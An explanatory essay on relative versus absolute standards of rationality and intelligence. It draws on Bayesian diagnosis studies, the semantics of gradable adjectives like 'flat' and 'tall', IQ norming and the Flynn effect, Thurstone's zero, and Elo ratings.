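# Relative and absolute intelligence: can any reasoner be called absolutely rational?

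## What it means to measure a reasoner, and against what

A reasoner is anything that uses information to form beliefs or choose actions, such as a person, an animal, a committee or a computer program. When we call a reasoner intelligent or rational, we are assessing how well it does this, and we need something to compare it with. Sometimes the comparison is openly relative, as when a teacher says that one pupil reasons better than the rest of the class. Other comparisons aim to be absolute. For example, a philosopher who says that a person's beliefs contradict each other is making a claim that would hold however badly everyone else reasoned. Much of the disagreement about whether people are rational, and about whether anything could be perfectly rational, arises because people don't state which comparison they are making.

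### One answer, three verdicts

A problem from medical diagnosis illustrates the difficulty. Of the women of a certain age who attend routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. The probability of a positive mammogram is 80% for a woman who has the disease and 9.6% for a woman who does not. If a woman tests positive, how probable is it that she has cancer? *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) adapted the problem from Eddy's *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine* (1982).

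Bayes' theorem, which carries the name of the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, gives the answer. Let H be the hypothesis that the woman has cancer and D the positive test, and read P(H | D) as "the probability of H given D". Then:

P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / [P(H) × P(D | H) + P(not-H) × P(D | not-H)]

The numerator is the probability that a woman both has cancer and tests positive, 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008. The denominator is the probability that she tests positive, whether or not she has cancer. Healthy women add 0.99 × 0.096 = 0.09504 to the 0.008, for a total of 0.10304. Dividing 0.008 by 0.10304 gives about 0.078, or 7.8%. Counting women gives the same result. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. About 95 of the 990 healthy women also test positive, so 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer.

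According to Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (2004), in *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts*, 95 out of 100 physicians whom Eddy asked put the probability of cancer given a positive test between 70% and 80%. The right answer was 7.7% in Eddy's version of the problem, which had a sensitivity of 79%. Eddy thought the physicians had confused this probability with the probability of a positive test given cancer. The study was informal and the group of physicians was unspecified, so its results don't show how the whole profession would do.

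A doctor might look at the problem for a few seconds and say 20%. She would be excellent compared with the physicians in Eddy's report, since she would miss by 12 percentage points and nearly all of them missed by more than 60. She would still be wrong by Bayes' theorem, because her answer is more than two and a half times the correct figure. But it may be close to the best one can expect from someone doing quick mental arithmetic.

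There is some evidence for that last verdict. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, Binder, Krauss and colleagues (2021) gave 111 medical students problems of this kind, with pocket calculators and no time limit. When the problem was presented as text with probabilities, 6% of the students solved it, and the median time for a correct answer was 9 minutes 59 seconds. That median is imprecise, since 6% of 111 is only about seven people, but even with the easiest version, a tree diagram filled with whole numbers of patients, a correct answer typically took nearly three minutes. But a doctor who has learned to picture 1,000 women can get to "8 in about 100" quite fast. How good 20% is as a quick answer therefore depends on whether we count that method as available to this doctor.

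### The three standards

The verdicts differ because each is based on a different comparison class, which is the set of actual or possible reasoners that a reasoner is judged against.

The *peer standard* measures a reasoner by its rank among other actual reasoners. The *ideal standard* measures it against the rules of correct inference, with no allowance for limited time, memory or computing power. In effect, it compares the reasoner with a single possible reasoner who never breaks the rules. The *feasibility standard* measures a reasoner against the best achievable performance, which can mean either the best its own hardware and time allow or the best any physical system could manage. These two limits can be far apart. A doctor near the limit of unaided human arithmetic is still far below the limit for machines, since a pocket calculator does the division above at once.

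The same answer can rank differently among different peers. A lecture handout from UC San Diego describes 24 German doctors who faced a similar problem (0.8% prevalence, 90% sensitivity, 7% false positives), for which Bayes' theorem gives about 9.4%. Eight answered 10% or less, eight answered between 50% and 80%, and eight answered 90%. An answer of 20% would have ranked ninth in this group, behind the eight who answered 10% or less, but sixth at worst among Eddy's hundred physicians.

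### Intelligence and rationality

Intelligence is a capacity to solve problems or reach goals. Rationality is how well a reasoner's beliefs and choices fit its evidence and aims. The two often go together, but an intelligent person can hold unsupported beliefs, and a less intelligent person can believe exactly what the evidence supports about the few things he considers.

Hoffrage and Gigerenzer describe a 59-year-old director of a university clinic, active in research and teaching, whom they call Dr. Average because his results were typical of the 48 physicians in their study. On the mammography problem, he added the sensitivity to the false-positive rate and got 90%. He was then given a problem about bowel cancer, stated in counts of people instead of percentages. "But that's so easy," he said, and correctly answered 15 out of 315. He had surely not become more intelligent between the two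 problems, so his first answer was a poor judgement by a man capable of a good one, at least when the numbers came in a form he could use.

Such cases make capacity hard to measure. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage compare the situation to testing a pocket calculator by entering binary numbers. The calculator would fail badly, but the tester would be wrong to conclude that it cannot multiply. The same effect appears in a group of physicians. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that 8% came close to the Bayesian answer to the mammography problem when they worked from probabilities, and 46% when they worked from frequencies. So a claim about intelligence leaves open which problems the reasoner is given, in what form and with how much time, and a claim about rationality leaves open which rules and evidence the reasoner is judged against.

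### Credence, coherence and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The doctor who says 20% has a credence of 0.2 that her patient has cancer. Credences are coherent when they obey the laws of probability, so her credence that the patient does not have cancer should be 0.8. *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning* (Mandel, 2014) distinguishes static coherence, which concerns credences held at one time, from dynamic coherence, which concerns how credences change with new evidence.

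Coherence alone does not show that the doctor made a mistake. As Mandel points out, a person's prior (her credence before she learns the test result) need not equal the base rate. A woman with several known risk factors faces a higher risk than the average for her age, and a doctor who knows this should start with a higher prior. By Bayes' theorem, 20% is the right answer for a doctor whose prior was about 2.9%, and even 75% is right for a prior of about 26%. Both answers are wrong here because the problem gives a figure of 1% and nothing else about the patient. In real cases, on the subjective version of Bayesianism that Mandel describes, two people with the same information can hold different credences and be equally good Bayesians.

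A test of coherence therefore needs several estimates from the same person. In the study *Overestimation of test effects in clinical judgment*, 50 health professionals estimated the probability of breast cancer before and after a mammogram, and the mammogram's sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy women it correctly clears). A researcher can then compare each clinician's estimate of the probability after the mammogram with the one that their other three estimates imply.

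Some philosophers think that there is more to rationality than coherence. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, imagine two brothers, Tom and Tim, who both believe that they are Superman and that Superman can fly. Tom also believes that he cannot fly, while Tim believes that he can. Tim is less rational in that more of his beliefs defy the evidence, but more rational in that his beliefs fit together. Fogal and Worsnip conclude that there are two kinds of rationality, coherence and responding correctly to reasons, which for belief are chiefly evidence. Other philosophers want to reduce the two kinds to one. If Fogal and Worsnip are right, there can be no single answer to which of two people is more rational, even when we know everything they believe, because the ideal standard contains more than one rule and the rules can rank people differently.

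Evaluating choices also requires utilities, which are numbers for how much someone values each outcome. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility. In the standard theory of rational choice, one should take the action with the highest expected utility. Eddy's physicians had to decide whether to perform a biopsy on a woman with a breast mass. Suppose a biopsy reduces utility by 1 unit whatever it finds, and leaving a cancer undetected reduces it by 10. With credence *p* in cancer, doing nothing has an expected loss of 10*p*, so a biopsy is the better choice whenever *p* is above 10%. At 7.8%, the correct credence, a doctor should wait. A doctor whose credence is 20% performs the biopsy, and so do the physicians who said 75%, so her better estimate doesn't help her patient. If the loss from a missed cancer is 20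 units, the threshold drops to 5% and all three credences lead to the correct choice. If the loss is only 4, the threshold is 25%, and she correctly waits while the physicians who said 75% perform the biopsy. Someone who scores decisions may therefore rank the same doctors differently from someone who scores beliefs.

### What a scale needs

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by the changes one can make to their numbers without losing information. Three of its four types matter here. An ordinal scale, the weakest of the three, records only order, as the hardness scale for minerals does, so 1, 2, 3 could be replaced by 1, 10, 1000. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the quantity measured, but the zero is a convention, so one can multiply every value by a positive constant and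 add a constant. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so one can only multiply every value by a positive constant, as when converting inches to centimetres.

"Twice as" makes sense only on a ratio scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the usual example of an object at 60 degrees Celsius, which is not twice as hot as one at 30. The ratio of the same two temperatures is 1.6 in Fahrenheit (140 to 86) and 1.1 in kelvins, which are measured from absolute zero.

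"Twice as intelligent" would therefore mean something only if intelligence had equal units and a true zero. Stevens did not think psychologists had such a scale. He put intelligence among the attributes they measure on ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales, and he saw no need to define zero intelligence. A later table of his, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, lists raw test scores as ordinal and standard scores (distances from a group's average, in units of the group's spread) as interval, with a question mark. Measurement theorists have since disagreed about whether psychological attributes can be measured at all.

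"Perfectly intelligent" requires a scale with a maximum, which a scale can have without a true zero, or lack despite having one. Length, for example, has a true zero but no maximum. A purely ordinal scale can have a maximum, since whatever ranks first still ranks first after any change that preserves order. It might therefore make sense to call a reasoner perfect at some task even if "twice as good" at that task meant nothing. A perfect test score does not necessarily mark the maximum of the ability being tested, since a harder test might separate people who all scored forty out of forty.

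The diagnosis problem has an exactly right answer, 7.8%, which has zero error on all three measures below. But how many times more wrong one answer is than another depends on the measure. In percentage points, an answer of 75% is about five and a half times as far from 7.8% as an answer of 20% is. In squared points, a common way to score forecasts, it is about thirty times as far. In log-odds (the logarithm of the probability for divided by the probability against), it is a little over three times as far. The choice of measure can also change which answer is closer. A doctor who ignored the test and answered 1% would be closer to 7.8% in percentage points than the doctor who answered 20%, but further away in log-odds.

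### Three ways of being relative

We can judge a reasoner relative to other reasoners, to a set of norms, or to resources. People tend to call all of these "relative" without distinguishing them, although each can vary while the others stay fixed.

The German doctors illustrate relativity to other reasoners, because the same answer would rank differently in another group. Answers are also judged relative to norms. With no one else to compare the doctor with, 20% would still miss 7.8%, but 7.8% is the target only under a particular set of rules, and other rules would set a different one. Suppose the woman does have cancer. Then 75% was closer to the fact than 7.8% was. Fogal and Worsnip distinguish reasons that depend on the facts, on a person's evidence and on what the person believes, and they argue that rationality cannot require anyone to respond to facts outside their knowledge. Someone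 who orders a gin and tonic and is served a convincing glass of petrol is not irrational to drink it. On their view the evidence sets the target, so the doctor's figure should be 7.8% whatever the biopsy later finds.

Judging a reasoner relative to its resources means considering the conditions it works under, such as how much time it has. Binder and colleagues cite a figure of about five minutes for the average family doctor's time with a patient. Their successful students typically needed twice that for the text version with probabilities. A doctor who settles for a rough answer in that time may be using it well, but the same answer would look careless from a researcher with an afternoon to spare.

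One verdict can be relative in several of these ways at once. The doctor's high rank among Eddy's physicians was a comparison with other people, but the ranking was based on distance from 7.8%, which comes from Bayes' theorem and not from a survey of doctors. In the most modest sense, an "absolute" verdict would not change with the population of other reasoners, though it could still depend on norms and resources. People who call someone rational seldom mention other reasoners, norms or resources, so it is unclear whether the threshold for "rational" depends on who is being compared, as it does for "tall", or lies at the end of a scale, as it seems to for "flat".

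## Whether "rational" is a word like "tall" or a word like "flat"

"Tall" and "flat" both come in degrees, but they have different kinds of threshold. The threshold for "tall" depends on the comparison group, so a boy who is tall for his class may be short for a basketball player. The threshold for "flat" seems to stay at the end of the scale, with no bumps at all. If "rational" works like "tall", a person is rational when she reasons well enough by the standards of some group. If it works like "flat", she has to be free of irrationality altogether, and then perhaps nobody is rational.

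### Unger and Lewis on "flat"

Peter Unger raised this worry about "flat" in *Ignorance* (1975), a book in defence of scepticism. Suppose we call a pavement flat, then notice that a desk is flatter. A flat surface has no bumps at all, so nothing could be flatter than it, and the pavement can't be flat. The desk is less flat than a mirror, and even the mirror has ridges under a strong enough microscope. Since something flatter is always possible, no physical object is really flat. Unger wanted to show the same for "certain". If we could always be more certain than we are, nobody is really certain of anything, and if knowledge requires certainty, nobody knows anything.

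David Lewis replied to Unger in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). He granted that nothing can be flatter than a flat thing, but denied that we had been wrong to call the pavement flat. He argued that how much precision a conversation requires depends on its context. "France is hexagonal", an example he took from J. L. Austin, is true enough for some purposes and not for others. When we first called the pavement flat, its bumps were too small to matter, and by that standard the desk was no flatter. If someone then says that the desk is flatter, this can be true only if small bumps matter, so we accept a stricter standard. The pavement is not flat by the new standard, but calling it flat was true enough under the old one. Lewis also noticed that standards rise more easily than they fall, which may be why Unger's argument is hard to dismiss once one has heard it.

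"Flat" still differs from "tall" on Lewis's reply. Context determines how much height counts as tall, which can be any point along the scale. The standard for "flat" is always the end of the scale, and context determines only how large a shortfall we may ignore.

### Kennedy's two kinds of adjective

Linguists call "tall" a relative gradable adjective and "flat" an absolute one. The standard account is Christopher Kennedy's, in *Vagueness and Grammar* (2007). Each adjective has a scale, and each object has a degree on that scale. Simplified, the account is:

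- x is tall if height(x) ≥ θ(C), where C is the comparison class and θ(C) is the height at which someone stands out in it.
- x is flat if flatness(x) is the maximum of the scale.
- x is wet if wetness(x) > 0.

"Wet" is absolute as well, but its threshold is at the bottom of its scale, so a single damp patch is enough to make something wet. Kennedy argues that speakers use an endpoint as the threshold when the scale has one. Height has no maximum, so they have to take the threshold for "tall" from the context.

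One test is whether "completely" can modify the word. A floor can be completely flat, but nobody is completely tall. However, "completely" sometimes just means "very", so Siscoe, in *Belief, Rational and Justified*, suggests checking whether more is still possible. Someone can be completely jealous of a friend's holiday while his wife is even more jealous, so "completely" doesn't mark a maximum there. But it is a contradiction to say that a cup is completely full and has room for more.

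Another way to tell "tall" from "flat" is to ask whether B can have the property when A has more of it. "Ann is taller than Bob" implies nothing about whether either of them is tall. "Table A is flatter than table B" implies that B is not flat, though A may have bumps too. "Towel A is wetter than towel B" implies that A is wet. "B is flat, but A is flatter" sounds worse than "Bob is tall, but Ann is taller", though Hawthorne and Logins (2020), in *Graded epistemic justification*, find it only a little awkward. They also describe Kennedy's negation test, in which "not pure" implies "impure" but "not tall" does not imply "short".

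The most important test for "rational" is a request to point to one of two things. People shown two pipes of middling length can point to "the long one", but people shown two doors that are both ajar can't point to "the closed one", even if one is nearly shut. The pattern reverses at the top of the scale. People can point to "the closed one" if one door is fully shut and the other slightly open, but they can't pick out "the long one" from the Pan-American Highway, at over 18,000 miles, and Australia's Highway 1, at over 9,000, because no ordinary threshold for "long" would exclude a 9,000-mile road. Siscoe gives these examples in *Rational Supererogation and Epistemic Permissivism* and adds a test of precision. Before take-off, a crew member can say that the aircraft door needs to be closed and is still open an inch, but a zoologist who hopes to beat the record of 33 feet can't reject a 31-foot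 snake by saying she needs a long one.

"Intelligent" behaves like "tall" on all these tests. "Completely intelligent" is odd. One pupil can be intelligent although another is more intelligent, and a pupil who is not intelligent need not be stupid. A teacher with two middling pupils could ask for "the intelligent one" and be understood to mean the more intelligent of the two. The threshold depends on the comparison class, since a dog that is intelligent for a dog would not be intelligent for a person. Intelligence could still have an upper limit, because the tests show how a word's threshold is set, not whether the quantity has a maximum. Speed, for example, has a maximum in the speed of light, yet "completely fast" is as odd as "completely tall".

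### Sorensen's thesis

Sorensen (1991), in *Rationality as an Absolute Concept*, put "rational" with "flat". His thesis has three steps:

1. Absolute concepts are best defined as absences. Flatness is the absence of bumps, curves and irregularities, and cleanliness is the absence of dirt.
2. "Rational" is an absolute concept.
3. Rationality is therefore the absence of irrationalities such as bias, circularity, dogmatism and inconsistency.

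The first step explains why such scales have a top, because nothing can be cleaner than something with no dirt on it. It also makes "irrational" a word like "wet", so a single circular argument is enough to make someone's thinking irrational.

An obvious objection is that a stone has no biases and never contradicts itself, yet nobody calls it rational. Sorensen could answer that "rational" applies only to things that reason, just as "clean" applies only to things that could be dirty. A harder case is a man with very few opinions, all well supported. On this definition he is rational, while a historian with thousands of well-supported beliefs and one prejudice is not. This may only show that we often want more from a thinker than an absence of faults, though some people will take it as a reason to reject the definition.

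The thesis becomes much more severe when we combine it with the demand for coherence, which many philosophers who study credences regard as a condition of perfect rationality. Two further premises are enough:

4. Incoherence is an irrationality. It is to credences roughly what inconsistency is to beliefs.
5. Every human being has incoherent credences.

It follows that no human being is rational.

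The fifth premise is hard to deny. The laws of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1. Smithies (2015) explains in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* that a coherent reasoner would therefore be certain of all logical truths. She would be equally confident of any two logically equivalent statements, and at least as confident of a statement's consequences as of the statement itself. There are infinitely many logical truths and no limit on how complicated they can be, so some will be beyond any finite mind.

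Even a logician can have good reasons to fall short of perfect coherence. Smithies borrows an example from David Christensen, who imagines that he has proved a fairly complex theorem and checked the proof several times. He would still be unwise to bet his house against a nickel that the proof is correct. If the house is worth $400,000, the bet has a positive expected value only if the chance of a mistake is below about one in eight million, and nobody who has made mistakes before should be that sure. But if the theorem is true, coherence requires a credence of exactly 1 in it, and with that credence he should take the bet.

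The doctors in the mammography problem would all fail too. Even a doctor who accepts the problem's figures and answers 8% instead of 7.8% is slightly incoherent, and Sorensen's definition makes no exception for slight incoherence.

Siscoe (2021), in *Does Being Rational Require Being Ideally Rational?*, calls this combination of views counterintuitive because it implies that all ordinary people are irrational. Following Lewis's reply to Unger, we could soften it by saying that people are rational by the standards of most conversations, where small faults don't matter, and irrational only by a philosopher's raised standard. "Rational" does seem to allow this adjustment. Siscoe describes a reporter who finds that a passer-by is suffering from psychosis and tells her crew that they need someone with rational beliefs about the wage gap. If a researcher on implicit bias says the same about a volunteer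 with a slight bias, he excludes far more people than she does.

Lewis's reply applies less clearly to logical omniscience. We can ignore the bumps on a pavement because they are small, but a person is unsure of infinitely many logical truths, and we need some measure of distance from coherence to say whether that is a small fault. A defender of Lewis could reply that conversations also limit which credences matter. If we are talking about whether it will rain, a man's doubts about an obscure theorem are as irrelevant as bumps on some other pavement. That reply covers much of everyday talk, but not the case of the logician, because his credence in the theorem is what we are discussing, and he is surely right not to bet his house.

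Philosophers also disagree about what the reply would preserve. Lewis thought that loose statements could be true, whereas Unger counted them as strictly false. If Unger is right, it is false to call a careful doctor rational, even if it is useful.

### Siscoe's two senses

Siscoe's solution is that Sorensen was right about one sense of "rational" and wrong about another. In the *sanctioning sense*, an attitude such as a belief or a credence is rational if it accords with reason. In the *capacity sense*, a person is rational if he has the ability to reason. Siscoe takes both definitions from the *Oxford English Dictionary* and argues that the word is ambiguous in the way "fair" is. It sounds like a joke to say that a man's complexion and his business dealings are both fair, because "fair" has to mean two things at once. Siscoe finds the same fault in "Sherlock and Watson's credence are both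 rational", even though Sherlock is rational and Watson's credence may be too.

Siscoe argues that "rational", in the sanctioning sense, passes the tests for an absolute adjective. Mary sees heavy rain and believes that it is raining heavily. Her belief is completely rational, and it would be a contradiction to add that she could have formed a more rational one. Speakers can also use the word more precisely when they need to. Siscoe imagines Tyler, who has had a C on every calculus test. He used to be sure he would get an A+ on the final and is now merely very confident of at least a B, which he needs to pass. His tutor can still tell him that they need to be rational about this and that he is too confident. The remark implies that Tyler is not yet rational, even though he has become more rational.

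Siscoe also ran surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In one, 20 native English speakers first saw two pipes, two elephants, two doors and two lines, and said which they would point to if someone asked for "the long one", "the large one", "the closed one" or "the straight one". Most picked the longer pipe and the larger elephant, and most said that neither door was closed and neither line was straight.

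They then read about Tyler and John, who had both got Cs on all their earlier tests and had studied the same amount for the latest one. Tyler was very confident of an A+, and John was very confident of an A. When asked which of the two had a rational degree of confidence, most people said neither. Only 25% thought they could use "rational" to tell the two students apart.

In a survey of 21 people, Siscoe kept the four pictures but replaced the students with Holmes and Watson. The survey described Holmes as a master detective with above-average reasoning, and Watson as someone who often made mistakes and reached conclusions more slowly. This time most people were willing to point to "the rational one", and they chose Holmes. Siscoe concludes that "rational" may be relative for people while remaining absolute for beliefs and credences.

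The results fit his view, but they are weak evidence for it. The quarter was five of 20 people, which is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 9% to 49%. The two stories also differ in more than one respect. Tyler and John are both well short of rational, whereas Holmes is close to the top of the scale, where even an absolute adjective can distinguish two things. People who thought of Holmes as fully rational and Watson as slightly irrational would have answered the same way even if "rational" had only the absolute sense. A story about two mediocre detectives would have been a better test.

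A third survey, also of 21 people, asked about two people looking out on a cloudless day. Mary believed that it was cloudy and raining, and John believed that it was hailing as well. Most respondents said that neither had rational beliefs. Siscoe places the pair in the middle of the scale, but they could equally be near the bottom. Someone who sees sunshine and believes it is raining is about as irrational as anyone can be about the weather. A relative adjective might fail there too, just as "long" fails for two enormous roads.

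The same survey had a question about "justified", which Siscoe thinks is relative. Bill knew his sapling had a 40% chance of reaching 100 feet, and Jay knew his had a 20% chance. Most people said they would point to Bill as the one who was justified in believing his tree would reach that height, although it probably wouldn't. Siscoe adds a case in which Frank saw his basketball team win and Joe heard about it from a co-worker. Frank is more justified than Joe in believing they won, but not more rational, since Joe's belief is already as rational as it can be.

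Hawthorne and Logins reach the opposite conclusion about "justified". They note that "completely justified" is natural English and that "not justified" seems to imply "unjustified", as expected of an absolute adjective. The ordinary speakers they asked tended to find "x is justified and y is more justified" slightly odd. Philosophers' answers were less consistent, and some epistemologists found the sentence perfectly clear, apparently because they had a theory on which it should be. Since careful people have applied much the same tests to a word very close to "rational" and disagreed, Siscoe's own intuitions about "rational" also call for some caution.

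A word's scale can have a maximum without the word meaning that maximum. Probability stops at 1, for example, but a likely event need not be certain. Hawthorne and Logins credit this example to the linguist Daniel Lassiter and use it to question Kennedy's rule that speakers take a word to mean the endpoint of its scale when there is one. So "completely rational" may mark a maximum without "rational" alone having to.

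### What Watson ought to believe

Siscoe took the example of Holmes and Watson from the philosopher Han Li. The two men have the same evidence, and it supports the solution that only Holmes finds. Watson has reasoned less well, but it seems harsh to call his belief irrational. Li concludes that a belief can be rational without being as rational as possible, which would make "rational" a threshold word after all.

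Siscoe answers that Watson never has two rational options. Until he sees how the evidence supports Holmes's solution, it would be irrational for him to adopt it, because he would be guessing. Once he sees it, he can no longer rationally keep his old belief. So Watson may be fully rational even when his belief differs from Holmes's, because it is the most rational one open to him. In *Rational Supererogation and Epistemic Permissivism*, Siscoe leaves open whether that is the right verdict or whether Watson was irrational all along. In the 2021 paper, he holds that rationality always requires the most rational attitude available, but that this attitude can differ between ideal agents and people like us.

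This avoids the conclusion that everyone is irrational. An ideal agent should be certain of the logician's theorem, while the logician should be highly confident of it but refuse the bet. Both can be fully rational, not just rational enough. The drawback is that what counts as "most rational" now depends on who is reasoning.

### The shifting threshold

Christensen and Smithies are associated with a rival view, on which the same person can be rational by one standard and not by another, much as a child can be tall for a toddler and short for a person. Smithies distinguishes ideal standards, which ignore human limitations, from ordinary standards, which take them into account. The logician's refusal to bet is reasonable by ordinary standards but falls short of ideal ones. For Smithies, which standard the logician really ought to follow depends on whether we are taking human limitations into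 account.

If this means that "rational" has a movable threshold, Siscoe's tests count against it. We should be able to lower the threshold until it falls between Tyler and John, and then point to John as the rational one, but most of Siscoe's respondents refused to do this. "Her belief is rational, but it could be more rational" should also sound as ordinary as "she is tall, but she could be taller", but such sentences about beliefs sound wrong to Siscoe.

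A defender can reply that absolute words vary with context more than Siscoe's account suggests. Siscoe discusses an objection of this kind by Assaf Toledo and Galit Sassoon. A kitchen knife can be clean with specks on it that would make a scalpel dirty, so perhaps even "clean" depends on the kind of object. Siscoe answers that these are loose uses, and that surgery allows less looseness than cooking. But when an object's purpose goes with its kind, as it does for knives and scalpels, both explanations predict that people will say nearly the same things. The same is true of "rational for someone with two minutes to decide".

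Smithies can give a better reply, because his account doesn't need a movable threshold. He ranks options once, from best to worst by ideal standards. Ideal rationality requires the option at the top. Ordinary rationality requires the best of the options that the person can take on the basis of good enough reasoning. The ranking stays fixed and only the set of options changes. Smithies illustrates this with Gary Watson's example of a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat. It would be best for the player to shake his opponent's hand, but he is so angry that he might hit his opponent with the racquet if he stayed, so the most reasonable thing he can do is leave the court at once.

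On this version, "rational" means "best", which makes it fully absolute by Sorensen's standard. Neither Tyler nor John is rational, because each could have been less confident. This version is very close to Siscoe's view. The main remaining disagreement is about a person who does the best she can. Siscoe can call her fully rational, while Smithies thinks that any ignorance of logic still departs somewhat from ideal rationality.

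On both views, whether the doctor's quick answer of 20% was fully rational still depends on which methods we count as available to her. We can't settle that from the grammar of "rational" or a survey about the word. Even if "rational" is a word like "flat", we still have to specify which possible ways of reasoning the best one must beat.

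## Comparison with other reasoners

People we can test are the easiest reasoners to compare someone with. We can find out that Ann solves more problems than Bob without knowing how well anyone could do. IQ tests, chess ratings and some tests of machine intelligence work this way.

### How an IQ test ranks people

The first IQs were ratios, not ranks. According to *Agreement between clinicians' and care givers' assessment of intelligence in Nigerian children*, the German psychologist William Stern proposed in 1912 to divide a child's mental age by their actual age. The Stanford-Binet test of 1916 expressed the result as a percentage, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical fifteen-year-old had an IQ of 150. "One and a half times" was meaningful on this scale only for children, because a forty-year-old with an IQ of 150 would have to perform like a typical sixty-year-old, who would probably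 do no better than a typical forty-year-old.

Modern tests compare people with others of their own age. The publisher first gives the test to a norm sample, a large group chosen to represent the population. If people of a given age in the sample have a mean raw score of μ and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of σ, a raw score of r becomes:

z = (r − μ) / σ

IQ = 100 + 15z

*Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms* gives the example of a ten-year-old with a raw score of 10 on one part of the Stanford-Binet. Ten-year-olds in the norm sample had a mean of 24.31 and a standard deviation of 3.37, so the child's z is −4.25. If this part were the whole test, the child's IQ would be about 36. Many publishers then find what share of the norm sample scored lower and replace z with the value that has the same share below it on a normal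 (bell-shaped) curve, so the IQ depends only on the child's rank in the sample.

On a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, an IQ of 150 is three and a third standard deviations above the mean, which about one person in 2,300 reaches. That mean and standard deviation are conventions, so an IQ of 150 does not mean one and a half times the intelligence of an IQ of 100. Some tests have used a standard deviation of 24, and on those the same person would have an IQ of 180.

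The method also limits how high a score can go, because the top score depends on how many people are ranked. If we ranked all eight billion or so people alive on a normal curve, the person in first place would have an IQ of about 195, whether she was close to perfect or only slightly less confused than everyone else.

### The Flynn effect

IQ test norms go out of date when scores rise. Through most of the twentieth century, each generation did better on IQ tests than the one before, a trend called the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. Two meta-analyses, which pool many studies, give similar estimates of the gain. Trahan, Stuebing and colleagues put it at 2.3 points per decade in *The Flynn Effect* (2014), and Pietschnig and Voracek put it at 2.8 in *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (2015).

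Suppose a man scores 74 on a test whose norms are 30 years old. At these rates the average person now scores between 107 and 108 on the old norms, so the same answers would give him about 66 or 67 on new ones. A score of around 70 or below is one of the usual criteria for intellectual disability, and since *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002) American states may not execute people with that condition. The age of the norms can therefore affect whether a state may execute a defendant, although it has no effect on how he reasons.

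Subtracting a fixed number of points is also only a rough correction, because the spread of scores can change along with the mean. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* reports that among Danish men tested for military service, the mean rose from 100 for those born in 1940 to 108.9 for those born in 1980, while the standard deviation fell from 15 to 12.2. From these figures, we can calculate that a performance that earned 130 among the men born in 1940 would earn about 126 among those born in 1980, a loss of four points, while one that earned 85 would earn about 71, a loss of 14. The Danish mean then fell slightly for men born after 1980, so newer norms don't always lower a score.

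Flynn himself was wary of concluding that people had become more intelligent. Projecting the gains back to 1900 would give the average person of that time an IQ of about 70 or less on modern norms, and he did not believe that half the population had been intellectually disabled. He thought that schooling and modern work had raised scores by making people more used to abstract classification and hypothetical questions. We can't tell from the scores alone whether people became more intelligent, since the scores show only that later groups outperformed earlier ones on these tests.

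### Thurstone's absolute zero

If intelligence had a true zero, we could say how much of it someone had without comparing them to anyone else. Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, believed he had found one. In *The Absolute Zero in Intelligence Measurement* (Thurstone, 1928), he claimed that we can locate the zero from how intelligence varies within age groups.

Thurstone first needed to put children of different ages on one scale. He had shown how to do this a year earlier in *The Unit of Measurement in Education Scales*, using results from a sentence-completion test. His method assumes that ability follows a normal curve within each school grade. A question that half of a grade answers correctly sits at that grade's mean, and one that 16% answer correctly sits one standard deviation above it. Neighbouring grades answer many of the same questions, so each shared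 question has a position in both grades. If we plot one set of positions against the other and the points fall on a straight line, the slope gives the ratio of the grades' spreads and the intercept gives the distance between their means. Thurstone found that the spread more than doubled between Grade II and Grade XII, whereas earlier researchers had assumed it was the same in every grade.

In a 1928 paper, Thurstone plotted the spread of scores against the mean for children of different ages on several intelligence tests. Older children had both a higher mean and a larger spread, and the points lay roughly on a straight line. He extended the line down to the point where the spread would be zero and took this as the absolute zero of intelligence. He reasoned that if intelligence can't be negative, a group whose average is zero can't vary at all.

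This requires the straight line to continue below the youngest children tested. The 1927 figures for the sentence test show how much that matters, although they are not the data he used for his zero. In units of the second graders' standard deviation, the Grade VI and Grade VIII means were 2.28 and 3.08 above the Grade II mean, and the standard deviations of the three grades were 1, 1.14 and 1.33. A line through Grades II and VI reaches zero spread about 16 units below the second-grade mean, but a line through Grades VI and VIII reaches it only 2.5 units below. The second line would imply that about one second grader in 180 had an ability below zero.

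Thurstone also had to assume that a group whose members don't differ in intelligence has none. But nearly every adult can tell three apples from two, so adults hardly differ in this ability, and none of them has zero ability. Very young children might likewise all have almost the same intelligence, at some level above zero.

Thurstone had been more cautious in 1927, when he warned that scales of this type have no real zero. He called his method absolute because its results did not depend on the units or distribution of the raw scores, "not in the sense of measurement from an absolute origin" (Bezruczko, 2000, *Thurstone, Measurement For a New Science*). Even if the later argument had worked, it would have fixed only the bottom of the scale, not the top.

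### Elo ratings and perfect play

Chess ratings don't need a norm sample, because the players supply the comparison by playing each other. The usual system is the work of Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score for A is:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If A's rating is 400 points higher, the exponent is −1 and A's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, so A should score about ten points for every one that B scores. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant the chess federation chooses. If K is 10, A gains about 0.9 rating points by beating B and drops about 9.1 by losing.

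These formulas use only the difference between the ratings. If the federation added 1,000 points to every player's rating, Magnus Carlsen's record of 2882 would become 3882, but all expected scores and later rating changes would stay the same. A high rating therefore means only that a player does well against other rated players, and it can't measure how far the best player is from perfect play.

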